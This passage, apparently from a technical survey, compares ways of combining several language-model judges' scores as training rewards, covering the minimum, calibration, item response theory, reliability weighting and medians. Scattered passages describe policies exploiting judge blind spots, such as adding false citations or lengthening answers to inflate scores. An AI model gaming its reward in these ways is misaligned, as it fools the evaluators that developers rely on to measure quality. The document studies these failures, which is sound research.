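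Random rejections did much less damage at this more lenient level. Policies trained with two of the four real judges declined 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals, compared with 4% to 5% under random rejections that produced a similar overall rate of declining. Policies trained with the other two judges declined only 3% and 7%.

A majority vote did not help when the panel was equally strict. Yue and Vance set the thresholds of five judges so that the majority accepted 35% of answers. This majority rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers, and the policies trained with it declined 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals. The judges tended to reject the same answers. When one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three did too 76% to 88% of the time. A looser majority rejected only two to four of the 12, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

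The effect of rewarding wrong answers was mostly limited to the training questions. One artificial judge accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for the policy to learn. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but only 35% to 36% on new questions, the same as chance. However, when a judge accepted long wrong answers, the policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The effect of false acceptances can therefore carry over to new questions if they follow a visible pattern.

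The study covers short factual questions, and the two categories it found lost, one of which was questions about which country a place is in, came from the same dataset. It is unknown whether the same thing happens in longer writing.

### What this means for requiring every judge's approval

In the arithmetic experiment, a policy that gets no reward for a correct sum in English can write the same sum in Chinese. In the question-answering experiment, the question about Yugoslavia's capital has only one right answer, so if the judge rejects "Belgrade", the best remaining choice is "I don't know". Yan and colleagues argue that a policy can find another good response after a false rejection, which holds for the sum but not for this question. Egashira and colleagues similarly argue that a policy would have nothing to learn from in a subject where the judge rejects every answer.

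Yue and Vance did not test the minimum, but by definition it gives the panel a blind spot if any judge has it, and a loophole only if every judge has it. Suppose each of five judges independently has a 20% chance of accepting a particular trick and a 20% chance of rejecting a particular category of good answers. If acceptance must be unanimous, the trick has a 0.03% chance of succeeding, but the panel has a 67% chance of rejecting the category. Under a majority vote, both chances are 5.8%.

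Real judges make many of the same mistakes, so the increase would be smaller, but their data suggest it would still be substantial. At the strictest setting, four judges each rejected between 56% and 61% of the Llama policy's right answers to the training questions. At least two of the other judges rejected 29% of the answers accepted by the judge with the 61% rejection rate. Requiring all four to approve would therefore reject at least 72% of the right answers (61% + 0.29 × 39%).

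At the more lenient setting, the four judges rejected six, five, five and two of the 12 former-state answers. A panel that accepts an answer only when all four judges accept it would reject at least six and possibly all 12. The judge that rejected only two did little damage on its own, but adding it to the panel could not undo the others' rejections. A developer could lower every judge's threshold until the panel accepted as many answers overall as a single judge, but whether that would stop the panel from rejecting so many former-state answers is untested.

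Even rejections that follow no pattern can do more than slow learning. When declining earns a fixed reward, as in the earlier example, adding judges can make declining earn a higher reward than answering. Yue and Vance saw something similar with a single grader, on a dataset whose answer key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, with the rejections spread over all kinds of question. The Llama policy declined 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs declined all of them.

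Unanimity has no such drawback if the judges' rejections are always right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checks that test only necessary conditions, so failing one is good evidence of an error but passing proves little. It warns that a failure is weaker evidence when the check is a language model prompted to look for errors, because the model can reject valid solutions.

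A developer can look for judges' blind spots before training. Yue and Vance recommend scoring the answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting the rejections for each kind of question. If a panel takes the minimum of its judges' scores, the count should use the combined verdict, because a category can pass most of the judges and still fail. For rule-based checks, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites correct answers in equivalent forms. Any rejection of these answers must be an error, so the test needs no human labels.

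## Does calibrating the judges fix the problem?

Calibration can stop a harsh judge from controlling the minimum, but random error still pulls the lowest score below the true quality. Researchers use the word for three different adjustments:

- A common scale makes a 6 from one judge mean the same as a 6 from another.
- Matching scores to observed frequencies makes 0.8 mean that about 80% of such responses are correct.
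- Choosing a pass mark sets how good a response must look before a judge accepts it.

Judges can share a scale and still give inaccurate probabilities. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) converted a reward model's scores into probabilities and got a probability of 0.90 for answers that were correct only 47% of the time. Five judges that all made this error would share a scale, but their probabilities would be too high.

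### Reward models have no natural zero

The minimum compares scores from different judges, so it needs a common scale. Reward models trained on preferences don't come with one. Developers usually train them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

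The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this constant can also differ between prompts, which makes a minimum across several reward models meaningless.

Suppose one reward model gives response A a 2 and response B a 0, while another gives A a 0 and B a 1. If the first model's scores for this prompt were 5 points higher, both minimums would come from the second model and B would win. If the second model's scores were 5 points higher, A would win. The mean prefers A by half a point in both cases. Subtracting each model's overall average doesn't solve this, because the offset could be +5 on one prompt and −5 on the next.

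Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the zero by adding a small penalty to the training loss:

loss = −log P(preferred response wins) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and η is a small positive number. Without the penalty, scores of 3 and 1 fit the data as well as scores of 1 and −1. With it, the second pair is better because it adds up to zero. A score of zero then marks the point halfway between the two responses in the training pair. On a new prompt, each model has to predict where that point lies, so some disagreement can remain. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need this penalty.

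Giving the judges a common zero did not fix the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues used the penalty in the best-of-n tests described earlier, where the minimum did worse than the mean in five of six comparisons.

Another option is to collect preferences between responses to different prompts. The constants then no longer cancel, so the data determine how they differ. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends such comparisons for a different reason: the responses tend to differ more in quality, so the pairs are easier to label correctly.

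### Learning a common scale from held-out responses

A developer can standardize the scores of any kind of judge by subtracting the judge's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores. Afrin and Shihab calculate both from responses set aside for this purpose. Standardizing puts the judges' scores on a common scale only if a one-point difference reflects the same difference in quality everywhere on a judge's scale. If it doesn't, they recommend learning the mapping to a common scale from labeled responses, for example with *isotonic regression*.

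Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting mapping from judge scores to quality that never decreases. Suppose responses that a judge scored 2, 4, 6 and 8 have average qualities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, with equally many responses at each score. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and maps the four scores to 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The average stays the same, but the values are less spread out, and a 4 and a 6 now get the same calibrated score.

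For a single judge, neither method can reverse the order of two responses, so neither makes the judge better at choosing between them. Both methods can change which response is chosen under the minimum by changing which judge's score is lowest. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) also lets the mapping depend on response length. This can reverse the order of two responses, and it improved the paper's rankings of policies by correcting for the judge's preference for long answers.

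A calibration set can be too small. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a judge on ten cases. The judge learned to match those ten cases instead of human judgment in general.

Calibration corrects only a judge's average offset, even with a large calibration set. Suppose a judge scores 2 points too low on coding prompts and 2 points too high on history prompts, and the set contains equal numbers of both. Its average offset is zero, so calibration changes nothing. On every coding prompt, it still behaves like the harsh judge in the earlier example, whose score set the reward 79% of the time. Afrin and Shihab warn that such prompt-specific offsets can remain after calibration.

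Even if a developer removes every offset on every prompt, random error still lowers the reward. With five judges whose random errors have an SD of 1 point, correcting the harsh judge reduces the reward's average shortfall from 2.1 points to 1.2, all of which comes from random error. Calibration also doesn't help when one judge is much noisier than the others but right on average, because that judge has no offset to remove.

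### When each judge gives its best estimate

A calibrated judge's scores match observed frequencies, so they have to account for the judge's unreliability. When there is only weak evidence that a response is excellent, the judge's score stays close to the average score. This makes each judge's score more accurate, but it can make the minimum across judges worse.

Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. A judge sees the quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Its best estimate is

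estimate = what the judge sees / (1 + σ²)

Calibration multiplies the raw score by 0.8 for a precise judge with σ = 0.5 and by 0.1 for a weak judge with σ = 3. A response of quality 2 therefore gets an average of 1.6 from the precise judge and 0.2 from the weak one. The table shows the results for a panel of these two judges.

| True quality | Precise judge's average estimate | Weak judge's average estimate | Average minimum | How often the weak judge sets the reward |
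|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −1.60 | 0.3% |
| −1 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.82 | 8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 99.7% |

The weak judge caps the reward of every good response near zero, its default estimate. It determines the reward much as a harsh judge would, but only for good responses. It gives almost no protection against bad responses, because it overrates a response of quality −2 by 1.8 points on average.

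After calibration, improving a response's quality from −2 to −1 raises the average reward by 0.78, while improving it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.12. The minimum of the calibrated scores ranks a response of quality 2 above one of quality 1 about 61% of the time, compared with 71% for the minimum of the raw scores and 92% for the precise judge alone. Calibration helps the minimum tell bad responses apart, but best-of-n has to choose among the best ones. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation scales up the small differences between good responses, which are now mostly the weak judge's noise.

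In the extreme case, a judge cannot tell correct responses from incorrect ones and gives every response the same score, the overall fraction that are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that such a judge has zero *expected calibration error*, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. If 30% of responses are correct, it scores each one 0.3, so the minimum across a panel that includes it can never exceed 0.3. A developer who chooses judges by calibration error alone could therefore include a useless one. Weighting judges by their precision would give this judge little influence, but under the minimum it sets the score of every response that all the other judges rate above 0.3.

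This kind of calibration fixes one problem, the inflated score of the best-of-n winner. If a single judge's scores are its best estimates, they already account for lucky errors, so the winner's score is right on average. This holds only if the candidates resemble the responses used for calibration.

### Moving the pass mark

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) defines a judge's threshold for a score as the quality at which the judge starts giving that score or a higher one. Developers can lower this threshold to compensate for requiring unanimity. Suppose again that judges have independent errors with an SD of 1 point.

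| Rule | Pass mark | Accepts a response of quality 7 | Accepts a response of quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 6 | 84% | 16% |
| All five must approve | 6 | 42% | 0.01% |
| All five must approve | 5.17 | 84% | 1.5% |
| Mean of five | 6.55 | 84% | 0.03% |

Lowering each judge's pass mark by 0.83 points restores the acceptance rate for good responses, and the panel still accepts far fewer bad ones than a single judge would. In this case, calibration fixes the minimum's downward bias. The mean of the five scores works better than the minimum because it is less noisy. If the judges shared all their errors, the five would act as one judge and accept 16% of the bad responses.

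The developer has to adjust the mark whenever the panel changes, as with a fixed reward for declining to answer. The overall acceptance rate can also look right even when the judges nearly always reject good answers in one category, as with the capitals of former states, which policies stopped naming.

Small changes to a judge's instructions can unintentionally shift its threshold. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) compared judges that explained a verdict before giving it with judges that explained it afterward. Those that gave the verdict first credited more of the criteria that responses met, but also more of the criteria that responses failed to meet.

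The same study found that a judge's agreement with reference labels is a poor guide to how useful it is in training. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, ratings from 0 to 10 matched the labels less often than true/false verdicts did in all four settings. Yet policies trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the ratings produced fewer ties. Zhang and colleagues added up the scores for each criterion instead of taking the minimum, but ties matter under the minimum too.

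### Why calibration can fail during training

A judge's scores are calibrated for a particular mix of responses, and training changes the mix. Suppose 90% of the responses that a judge scores 0.8 are ordinary answers, of which 85% are correct. The other 10% contain an impressive but false citation, and 35% of those are correct. Overall, 80% are correct, so the score is calibrated. If the policy learns to add false citations until half of the responses with this score contain one, only 60% will be correct, although the judge hasn't changed.

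A judge calibrated on one policy's responses can still misjudge another's, which Landesberg and Narayan call *transport failure*. They calibrated a judge on one policy and tested it on four others that answered the same prompts, using GPT-5's scores as the reference. The calibration held for three of them, but for the fourth, a deliberately unhelpful policy, the calibrated scores were too high by an average of 0.31. They recommend checking a small labeled sample from each new policy, and in reinforcement learning every checkpoint is in effect a new policy. Their basic check compares only averages, so it can miss errors that cancel out or that misrank responses to the same prompt.

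Afrin and Shihab state what calibration would have to achieve for their bound on overrating to hold when each new response can depend on earlier scores. Let zₖ be the error in the panel's mean score for the kth response. For every number λ, the condition is

E[e^(λzₖ) | everything observed before response k] ≤ e^(λ²v/2)

The error on the next response must still average zero, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, whatever came earlier in the search. A policy in training tends to violate this condition because once a trick has earned a high score, the policy uses it more often, so the next error is predictably positive. Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee does not cover training in which the condition can fail.

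On Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced the correlation between different reward models' rankings, especially with a weak KL penalty. A common scale fitted to the original policy's responses may therefore not fit responses from later in training.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured a judge's calibration during training. The judge, a 26-billion-parameter model built by their employer, estimated the probability that a mathematics answer was correct. They calibrated it once, on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, and then used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. The policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training with an answer key. The judge's calibration error on the policy's answers was 0.074. The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training,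 so the policy did not learn to inflate the score.

The calibration did not hold on harder problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. With a pass mark of 0.5, it would have accepted only 65% of the correct answers. Its scores were too high on average but too low for many correct answers, so shifting them all by the same amount could not have fixed both errors. The harder problems caused the miscalibration, not the training, but the same error could occur if a developer moved a policy on to harder material.

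Calibrating judges on one subject can also create differences between them on others. Agnihotri and Kapoor built a second judge from the same underlying model and calibrated both on mathematics. In each of four other subjects, this reduced the first judge's calibration error and increased the second's. On instruction following, the first judge's error after calibration was 0.075 and the second's was 0.300. In a panel, these two judges would be reasonably well matched on mathematics but not on instruction following.

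### Rewards from item response theory

*Item response theory* comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that a student answers a question correctly depends only on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty (*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, 2026). An extended version adds a severity for each rater, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to language models. Because several judges rate the same responses, this version can estimate how harsh each judge is without reference labels. It removes constant differences in harshness, but it can't describe a judge that is harsh only about code, because it gives each judge a single severity.

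Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use this kind of model to set the reward in GRPO. Responses take the place of students, and rubric criteria take the place of questions. A response of quality z meets criterion j with probability

Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty. Its *discrimination*, aⱼ, measures how sharply the criterion separates good responses from bad ones. Each training step works as follows:

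1. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and a judge gives a pass or fail on each criterion.
2. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text and the prompt.
3. The method finds the quality that best explains each response's verdicts, assuming that quality is normally distributed. This is the reward.
4. The network learns from the new verdicts, so its estimates follow the policy as it changes.

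Suppose a rubric has four criteria with a discrimination of 2 and one with a discrimination of 0.2, all with a difficulty of 0, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The item response model gives a response that meets all five criteria a reward of 0.87. Failing the weak criterion lowers the reward to 0.79, and failing one of the strong ones lowers it to 0.32. Taking the minimum would give zero in both cases. The item response model therefore keeps an uninformative criterion from controlling the reward.

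With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the method met 75.1% of criteria on average across four datasets, compared with 73.4% for an ordinary weighted sum. With two other policies, the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other. Yazdani and colleagues trained each version once and did not test the minimum.

They also tested which kinds of judge noise the method could handle by flipping verdicts and measuring how closely the resulting advantages matched those from noise-free verdicts. The table compares the method with counting the criteria a response meets. Each kind of noise flips the same number of verdicts on average.

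| Verdicts flipped | Gain from item response theory, in percentage points of similarity |
|---|---|
| Random verdicts on 30% of criteria | +5.1 |
| Verdicts on the least discriminating criteria | +2.0 |
| Verdicts on criteria with hedged wording | +1.4 |
| Verdicts on the longest criteria | +1.3 |
| Fails changed to passes, on all criteria | +0.7 |
| A mixture of random flips and false passes | +0.1 |
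| Random verdicts on all criteria | −0.8 |
| Fails changed to passes, mainly for longer responses | −1.2 |

The method helped most when the noise affected only some criteria, because the verdicts on those criteria stopped agreeing with the rest and the model gave them less influence. When the noise affected all the criteria, there were no better ones to rely on, so the results were close to those of simple counting, slightly better for false passes and slightly worse for random flips. The method did worst when the judge was lenient toward long responses. These responses pass many criteria together, just as high-quality responses do, so the method cannot detect this shared error from the judge's own verdicts.

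The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. If a safety criterion has little to do with the others, the model will classify its verdicts as uninformative, and a failure on it will have little effect on the score. A developer who chose the minimum so that one serious fault could give a response a low score would lose that protection.

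## Do averaging, weighting or discarding disputed scores work better?

The item response model gives unreliable verdicts less influence by fitting a statistical model to all of them. Developers can do this more simply by giving reliable judges more weight, discarding responses that the judges disagree about, or using the median score. All three reduce the effect of a single bad score compared with the minimum or its milder versions, the soft minimum and the variance penalty. Few studies have tried them in training, and the results conflict.

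### Weighting judges by reliability

If the judges' errors are independent and the weights add up to 1, a weighted mean is most precise when each judge's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its error.

1. The error of the weighted mean has variance Σwⱼ²vⱼ.
2. To minimize this while the weights still add up to 1, set its derivative with respect to each weight equal to the same constant, ν. This gives 2wⱼvⱼ = ν, so wⱼ is proportional to 1/vⱼ.
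3. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives an error variance of 1/Σ(1/vⱼ).

If four judges have an error SD of 1 and a fifth has an error SD of 3, inverse-variance weighting gives each of the four 24.3% of the weight and the noisy judge 2.7%. The error variance is then 0.24, compared with 0.52 for the plain mean. Dropping the noisy judge and averaging the other four gives 0.25, so the developer mainly needs to know which judge is noisy.

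Weighting does not protect against a policy that tricks the judges. If the policy finds a way to add 6 points to one good judge's score, the reward rises by 1.5 points, compared with 1.2 under the plain mean. Weights fixed before training also don't adjust when the policy learns to fool a previously reliable judge.

For correlated errors, Afrin and Shihab give the general rule that the best weights are proportional to

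Σ⁻¹**1**

where Σ is now the matrix of the judges' error variances and covariances, and **1** is a column of ones. Suppose all five judges have an error variance of 1, but three are near-copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.9. The rule gives each near-copy 12% of the weight and each of the other two judges 33%, so the three copies together count as roughly one judge. The error variance is 0.33, compared with 0.42 for the plain mean.

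The best weighted average can give a judge a negative weight. If two judges have error SDs of 1 and 3 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weights are 1.07 and −0.07. Subtracting a little of the noisier judge's score cancels some of the error the two share. But in training, a negative weight rewards the policy for lowering that judge's score. Afrin and Shihab allowed only nonnegative weights in their August 2026 audit, and their weighted panel did about as well as the plain mean.

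### Estimating reliability without labels

These weights depend on the judges' errors, and measuring errors normally requires knowing the true quality. But if the errors are independent, the scores alone are enough to estimate their variance. Two judges' scores then vary together only because both depend on quality, so their covariance equals the variance of quality. If that covariance is 1 and a judge's scores have a variance of 10, the remaining 9 is the judge's error variance.

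Shared errors break this method because they also make scores vary together. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate the two. For numerical scores, their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. Its entries show which pairs of judges remain related after accounting for all the others.
2. Split this matrix into S − L. S contains direct links between a few particular judges, while L contains the effects of a small number of hidden factors that influence many judges.
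3. Treat the strongest factor in L as quality and the others as shared errors.
4. Weight each judge by how closely its scores follow the quality factor.

A second version handles pass/fail verdicts and preferences by comparing three groups of judges whose errors are roughly independent between groups. Across 12 public datasets, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores. These datasets measure accuracy on fixed responses, not on responses from a policy that adapts to the judges.

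The third step assumes that the judges agree mainly because of quality. Suppose four of five judges overrate long answers, and length is unrelated to quality. Quality and the shared error each have a variance of 1, and each judge's own error has a variance of 0.5. The fifth judge is the most accurate, and the best weights would give it 69% of the total. CARE's rule would give it only 12%, because the strongest factor is the mixture of quality and length that the other four judges' scores reflect. With CARE's weights, the combined score would have an error variance of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the plain mean and 0.35 for the best weights.

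CARE's theoretical guarantee for numerical scores doesn't cover an error that pushes every judge's score in the same direction. The guarantee assumes that quality and shared errors affect the judges in orthogonal patterns. If quality raises every judge's score, an orthogonal error must raise some judges' scores and lower others'. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor when the strongest factor may not be quality. This is consistent with the earlier proof that an error shared by the whole panel can't be detected from scores alone. In the August audit, CARE did no better than the plain mean.

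### Confidence weights and dropped responses

Liu and colleagues weight judges by how confident they are about each response, which requires no labels. Their method, RaRE, reads the probability pⱼ(k) that judge j assigns to each rating k from 1 to 5. It then calculates the judge's expected rating Eⱼ, the variance Vⱼ of its ratings, and a confidence cⱼ:

Eⱼ = Σ k pⱼ(k)

cⱼ = 1 / (1 + Vⱼ)

reward = Σ cⱼEⱼ / (5 Σ cⱼ)

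Suppose one judge gives a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1, while another gives a 2 or a 4 with equal probability. Their expected ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, and their confidences are 0.92 and 0.50. Weighting by confidence gives a rating of 3.71 and a reward of 0.74. The plain average rating is 3.55.

RaRE also drops disputed responses. It divides the gap between the highest and lowest ratings by 4, the largest possible gap, and drops the response if the result exceeds a threshold τ. A dropped response gets the mean reward of the other responses in its GRPO group, so its advantage is zero and it does not affect the update. In the example, the result is 0.275, just below the threshold of 0.30 used for medical questions.

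Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with several versions of the reward. The table shows scores on the English part of HealthBench.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
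| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain mean, disputed responses dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

The plain mean of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone. The full method beat all five single judges that Liu and colleagues tried, and it still ranked first when a model from another company regraded the responses. It also beat GPT-4o, a more expensive single judge, and its judge calls cost about a quarter as much. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the full method scored 0.412, against 0.406 for the best single judge and 0.363 for the plain mean. Its lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant across five training runs.

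Neither part of the method was reliable by itself. Combining two judges using only confidence weights did slightly worse than using either judge alone. Dropping disputed responses helped with the first pair of judges, but with plain ratings from the second pair, it did worse than either judge alone. In another run, GPT-4o-mini alone set the reward, and the second judge only helped identify disputed responses. This run scored 0.342, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini without the filter.

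The threshold also had a large and erratic effect. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the plain mean of Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.314 with no filter.

| Threshold τ | Responses dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

It is hard to see why dropping 2% of responses would do substantial harm while dropping 5% helped. Variation between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The confidence intervals for HealthBench account only for the choice of test prompts, so they don't show how much results vary between runs.

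A judge can also be confident and wrong. Liu and colleagues measured a judge's confidence by the probability of its most likely rating, then used it either to weight the judges or to pick the more confident one. Models trained with either method scored below the untrained model.

### When one judge beat five

In *EvoLM*, a single small judge produced a better policy than any of five ways of combining five judges. The five combinations scored as follows.

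| Rule | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Single judge | 69.3% |
| Share of votes minus a penalty for disagreement | 67.7% |
| Average score | 67.3% |
| Average score margin | 66.4% |
| Average score margin plus a bonus for agreement | 66.2% |
| Majority vote | 66.2% |

(The two margin rules also rewarded correctly formatted rubrics.)

The panel in this setup was much weaker than RaRE's best pair of judges. Three of its five members had only about 1 billion parameters, and the plain average gave them 60% of the weight. RaRE's two judges were about equally useful alone and did best on different kinds of medical question.

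Second, the panel influenced the policy less directly. In *EvoLM*, one model both answers questions and writes the rubrics for grading the answers. The margin and agreement rules reward it for writing rubrics that help the judges tell better responses from worse ones, so these results are partly about learning to write rubrics.

The single judge's lead may not come from the combination rule. When *EvoLM* replaced its 1.7-billion-parameter judge with larger, more accurate single judges, the policies scored between 66.5% and 69.0%, so switching to another single judge changed the result about as much as switching to a panel.

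In both studies, a plain average did worse than the best single judge. But a developer learns which judge is best only after training a policy with each one, which takes a lot of compute. Averaging might still make sense if it beat a judge picked at random, but the evidence for that is mixed. Liu and colleagues tested one plain average without a filter. The policy trained on it scored 0.307 on HealthBench, while policies trained on each of its two judges alone averaged 0.317. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 0.363, slightly above both single-judge policies (0.360 and 0.345).

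### Medians and other robust averages

The median does not require reliability estimates or confidence scores, and a minority of extreme scores cannot move it far. A *trimmed mean* discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. For five judges with independent normal errors and an SD of 1, the error variance is 0.20 for the mean, 0.23 for the mean of the middle three scores and 0.29 for the median. The trimmed mean and median are slightly less precise here, but one very noisy judge affects them less than it affects the mean.

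| Rule | Error variance, five equal judges | Error variance, one judge with an SD of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Median | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 2.2 |

The median does even better against rare blunders. In the earlier example where each judge blunders on 5% of responses, the minimum of five scores is wrong for 23% of responses. The median is wrong only if at least three judges blunder on the same response, which happens for about 0.1%.

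A median needs at least three judges to differ from the mean. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) graded simulated legal consultations using the median score from three frontier models. They excluded any judge from the same company as the model under test, which sometimes left only two judges.

If each judge scores several attributes, such as accuracy and clarity, the panel can use a *geometric median*. *RoPoLL* defines this as the point z with the smallest total distance to the judges' lists of scores:

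minimize over z: Σ ‖z − yᵢ‖

where yᵢ is judge i's list. The calculation starts at the mean, gives each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops moving. A judge that gives one attribute 0 and another 5 may look plausible on each attribute separately, but its combination of scores is far from the others'. If each judge gives a single number and there is an odd number of judges, the geometric median is just the ordinary median.

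*RoPoLL* compared the mean with the geometric median on panels of three judges, drawn from 13 open models, after replacing some of their scores with bad ones. When 30% of the scores were random extremes, one small panel had a typical error of 1.18 points on a 0-to-4 scale with the geometric median and 1.45 with the mean. A single judge with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. The two rules differed much less when the bad scores were zeros or reversals of the original scores.

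With extreme outliers, the mean's error reached 4,951 points, compared with 9.2 for the geometric median. This is the most dramatic result, but it is less relevant in practice because developers can limit scores to the valid 0-to-4 range, which makes both errors impossible.

Without corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's and typically about 1% higher. *RoPoLL* also tested ordinary noise by replacing scores with the true score plus a normally distributed error. The mean was slightly better in that test, as theory predicts. The paper recommends the geometric median on the assumption that real judge failures will be biased rather than just noisy.

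In one common failure, software cannot read a judge's answer and may record a zero. This happened for 0.6% of scores on one dataset and 3.4% on another, and for 33% of the smallest judge's scores in the worst case. If five judges each failed independently 3.4% of the time, at least one would fail on 16% of responses, and taking the minimum would give those responses a reward of zero. Taking the median would almost always avoid this. Developers can also prevent the problem under any aggregation rule by repeating the request or treating the score as missing.

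*RoPoLL* did not train a policy on its scores, so it does not show whether a better estimate of quality leads to a better policy.

### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead randomly removes a fraction of the rubric's criteria at each training step and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. The method requires no extra judge calls.

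The idea is that a policy cannot depend on a trick that satisfies only one criterion if that criterion is often missing. Suppose criterion k has weight wₖ, and δₖ is the difference between a response's verdict on it and the group's average verdict. With the full rubric, the response's advantage before scaling is Σwₖδₖ. If each criterion is removed independently with probability f, the average advantage falls by the factor 1 − f, which GRPO's scaling cancels. Its variance is

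f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

One response might be better than its group on a single criterion with a weight of 4, while another is better on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If every δₖ is 0.5, both have a full advantage of 2. At f = 0.5, the advantage has a standard deviation of 1 for the first response and 0.5 for the second, so relying on one criterion is rewarded less consistently. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

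The experiments used Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on medical and science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini set the reward during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded responses to separate test prompts. In the ordinary 8-billion-parameter medical run, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

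| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Peak scores were similar, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain less from dropout. In the medical run, removing 60% of the criteria was worse than removing none.

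Random removal works less well when several criteria repeat the same requirement. If three criteria overlap in this way and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a group raises that chance to 50%, and this method did better for every model size in both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most lowered the medical score to 27.0%, below the ordinary run.

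These experiments used a single judge and a weighted sum of criteria. The same idea could apply to a panel that takes the minimum score, though Yang and colleagues did not test this. If five judges gave scores of 8, 7, 8, 7 and 3, leaving out two at random would make the reward 3 in 60% of cases and 7 in the rest, for an average of 4.6. This would reduce the influence of an unreliable low scorer, but also that of a judge that had found a real fault.

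### Outvoting the judge that is right

All of these rules can suppress a correct low score. If the 3 among those scores is right, the mean is still 6.6 and the median 7. Inverse-variance weights help only if the judge that gave the 3 already has a good record. Dropping the disputed response neither rewards nor penalizes it, so training does not teach the policy to stop producing responses like it.

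In an example from Liu and colleagues' training logs, a rubric required the response to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, but the response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek judge correctly gave it a low score of 1.96. The plain mean would have been about 3.5, but RaRE dropped the response.

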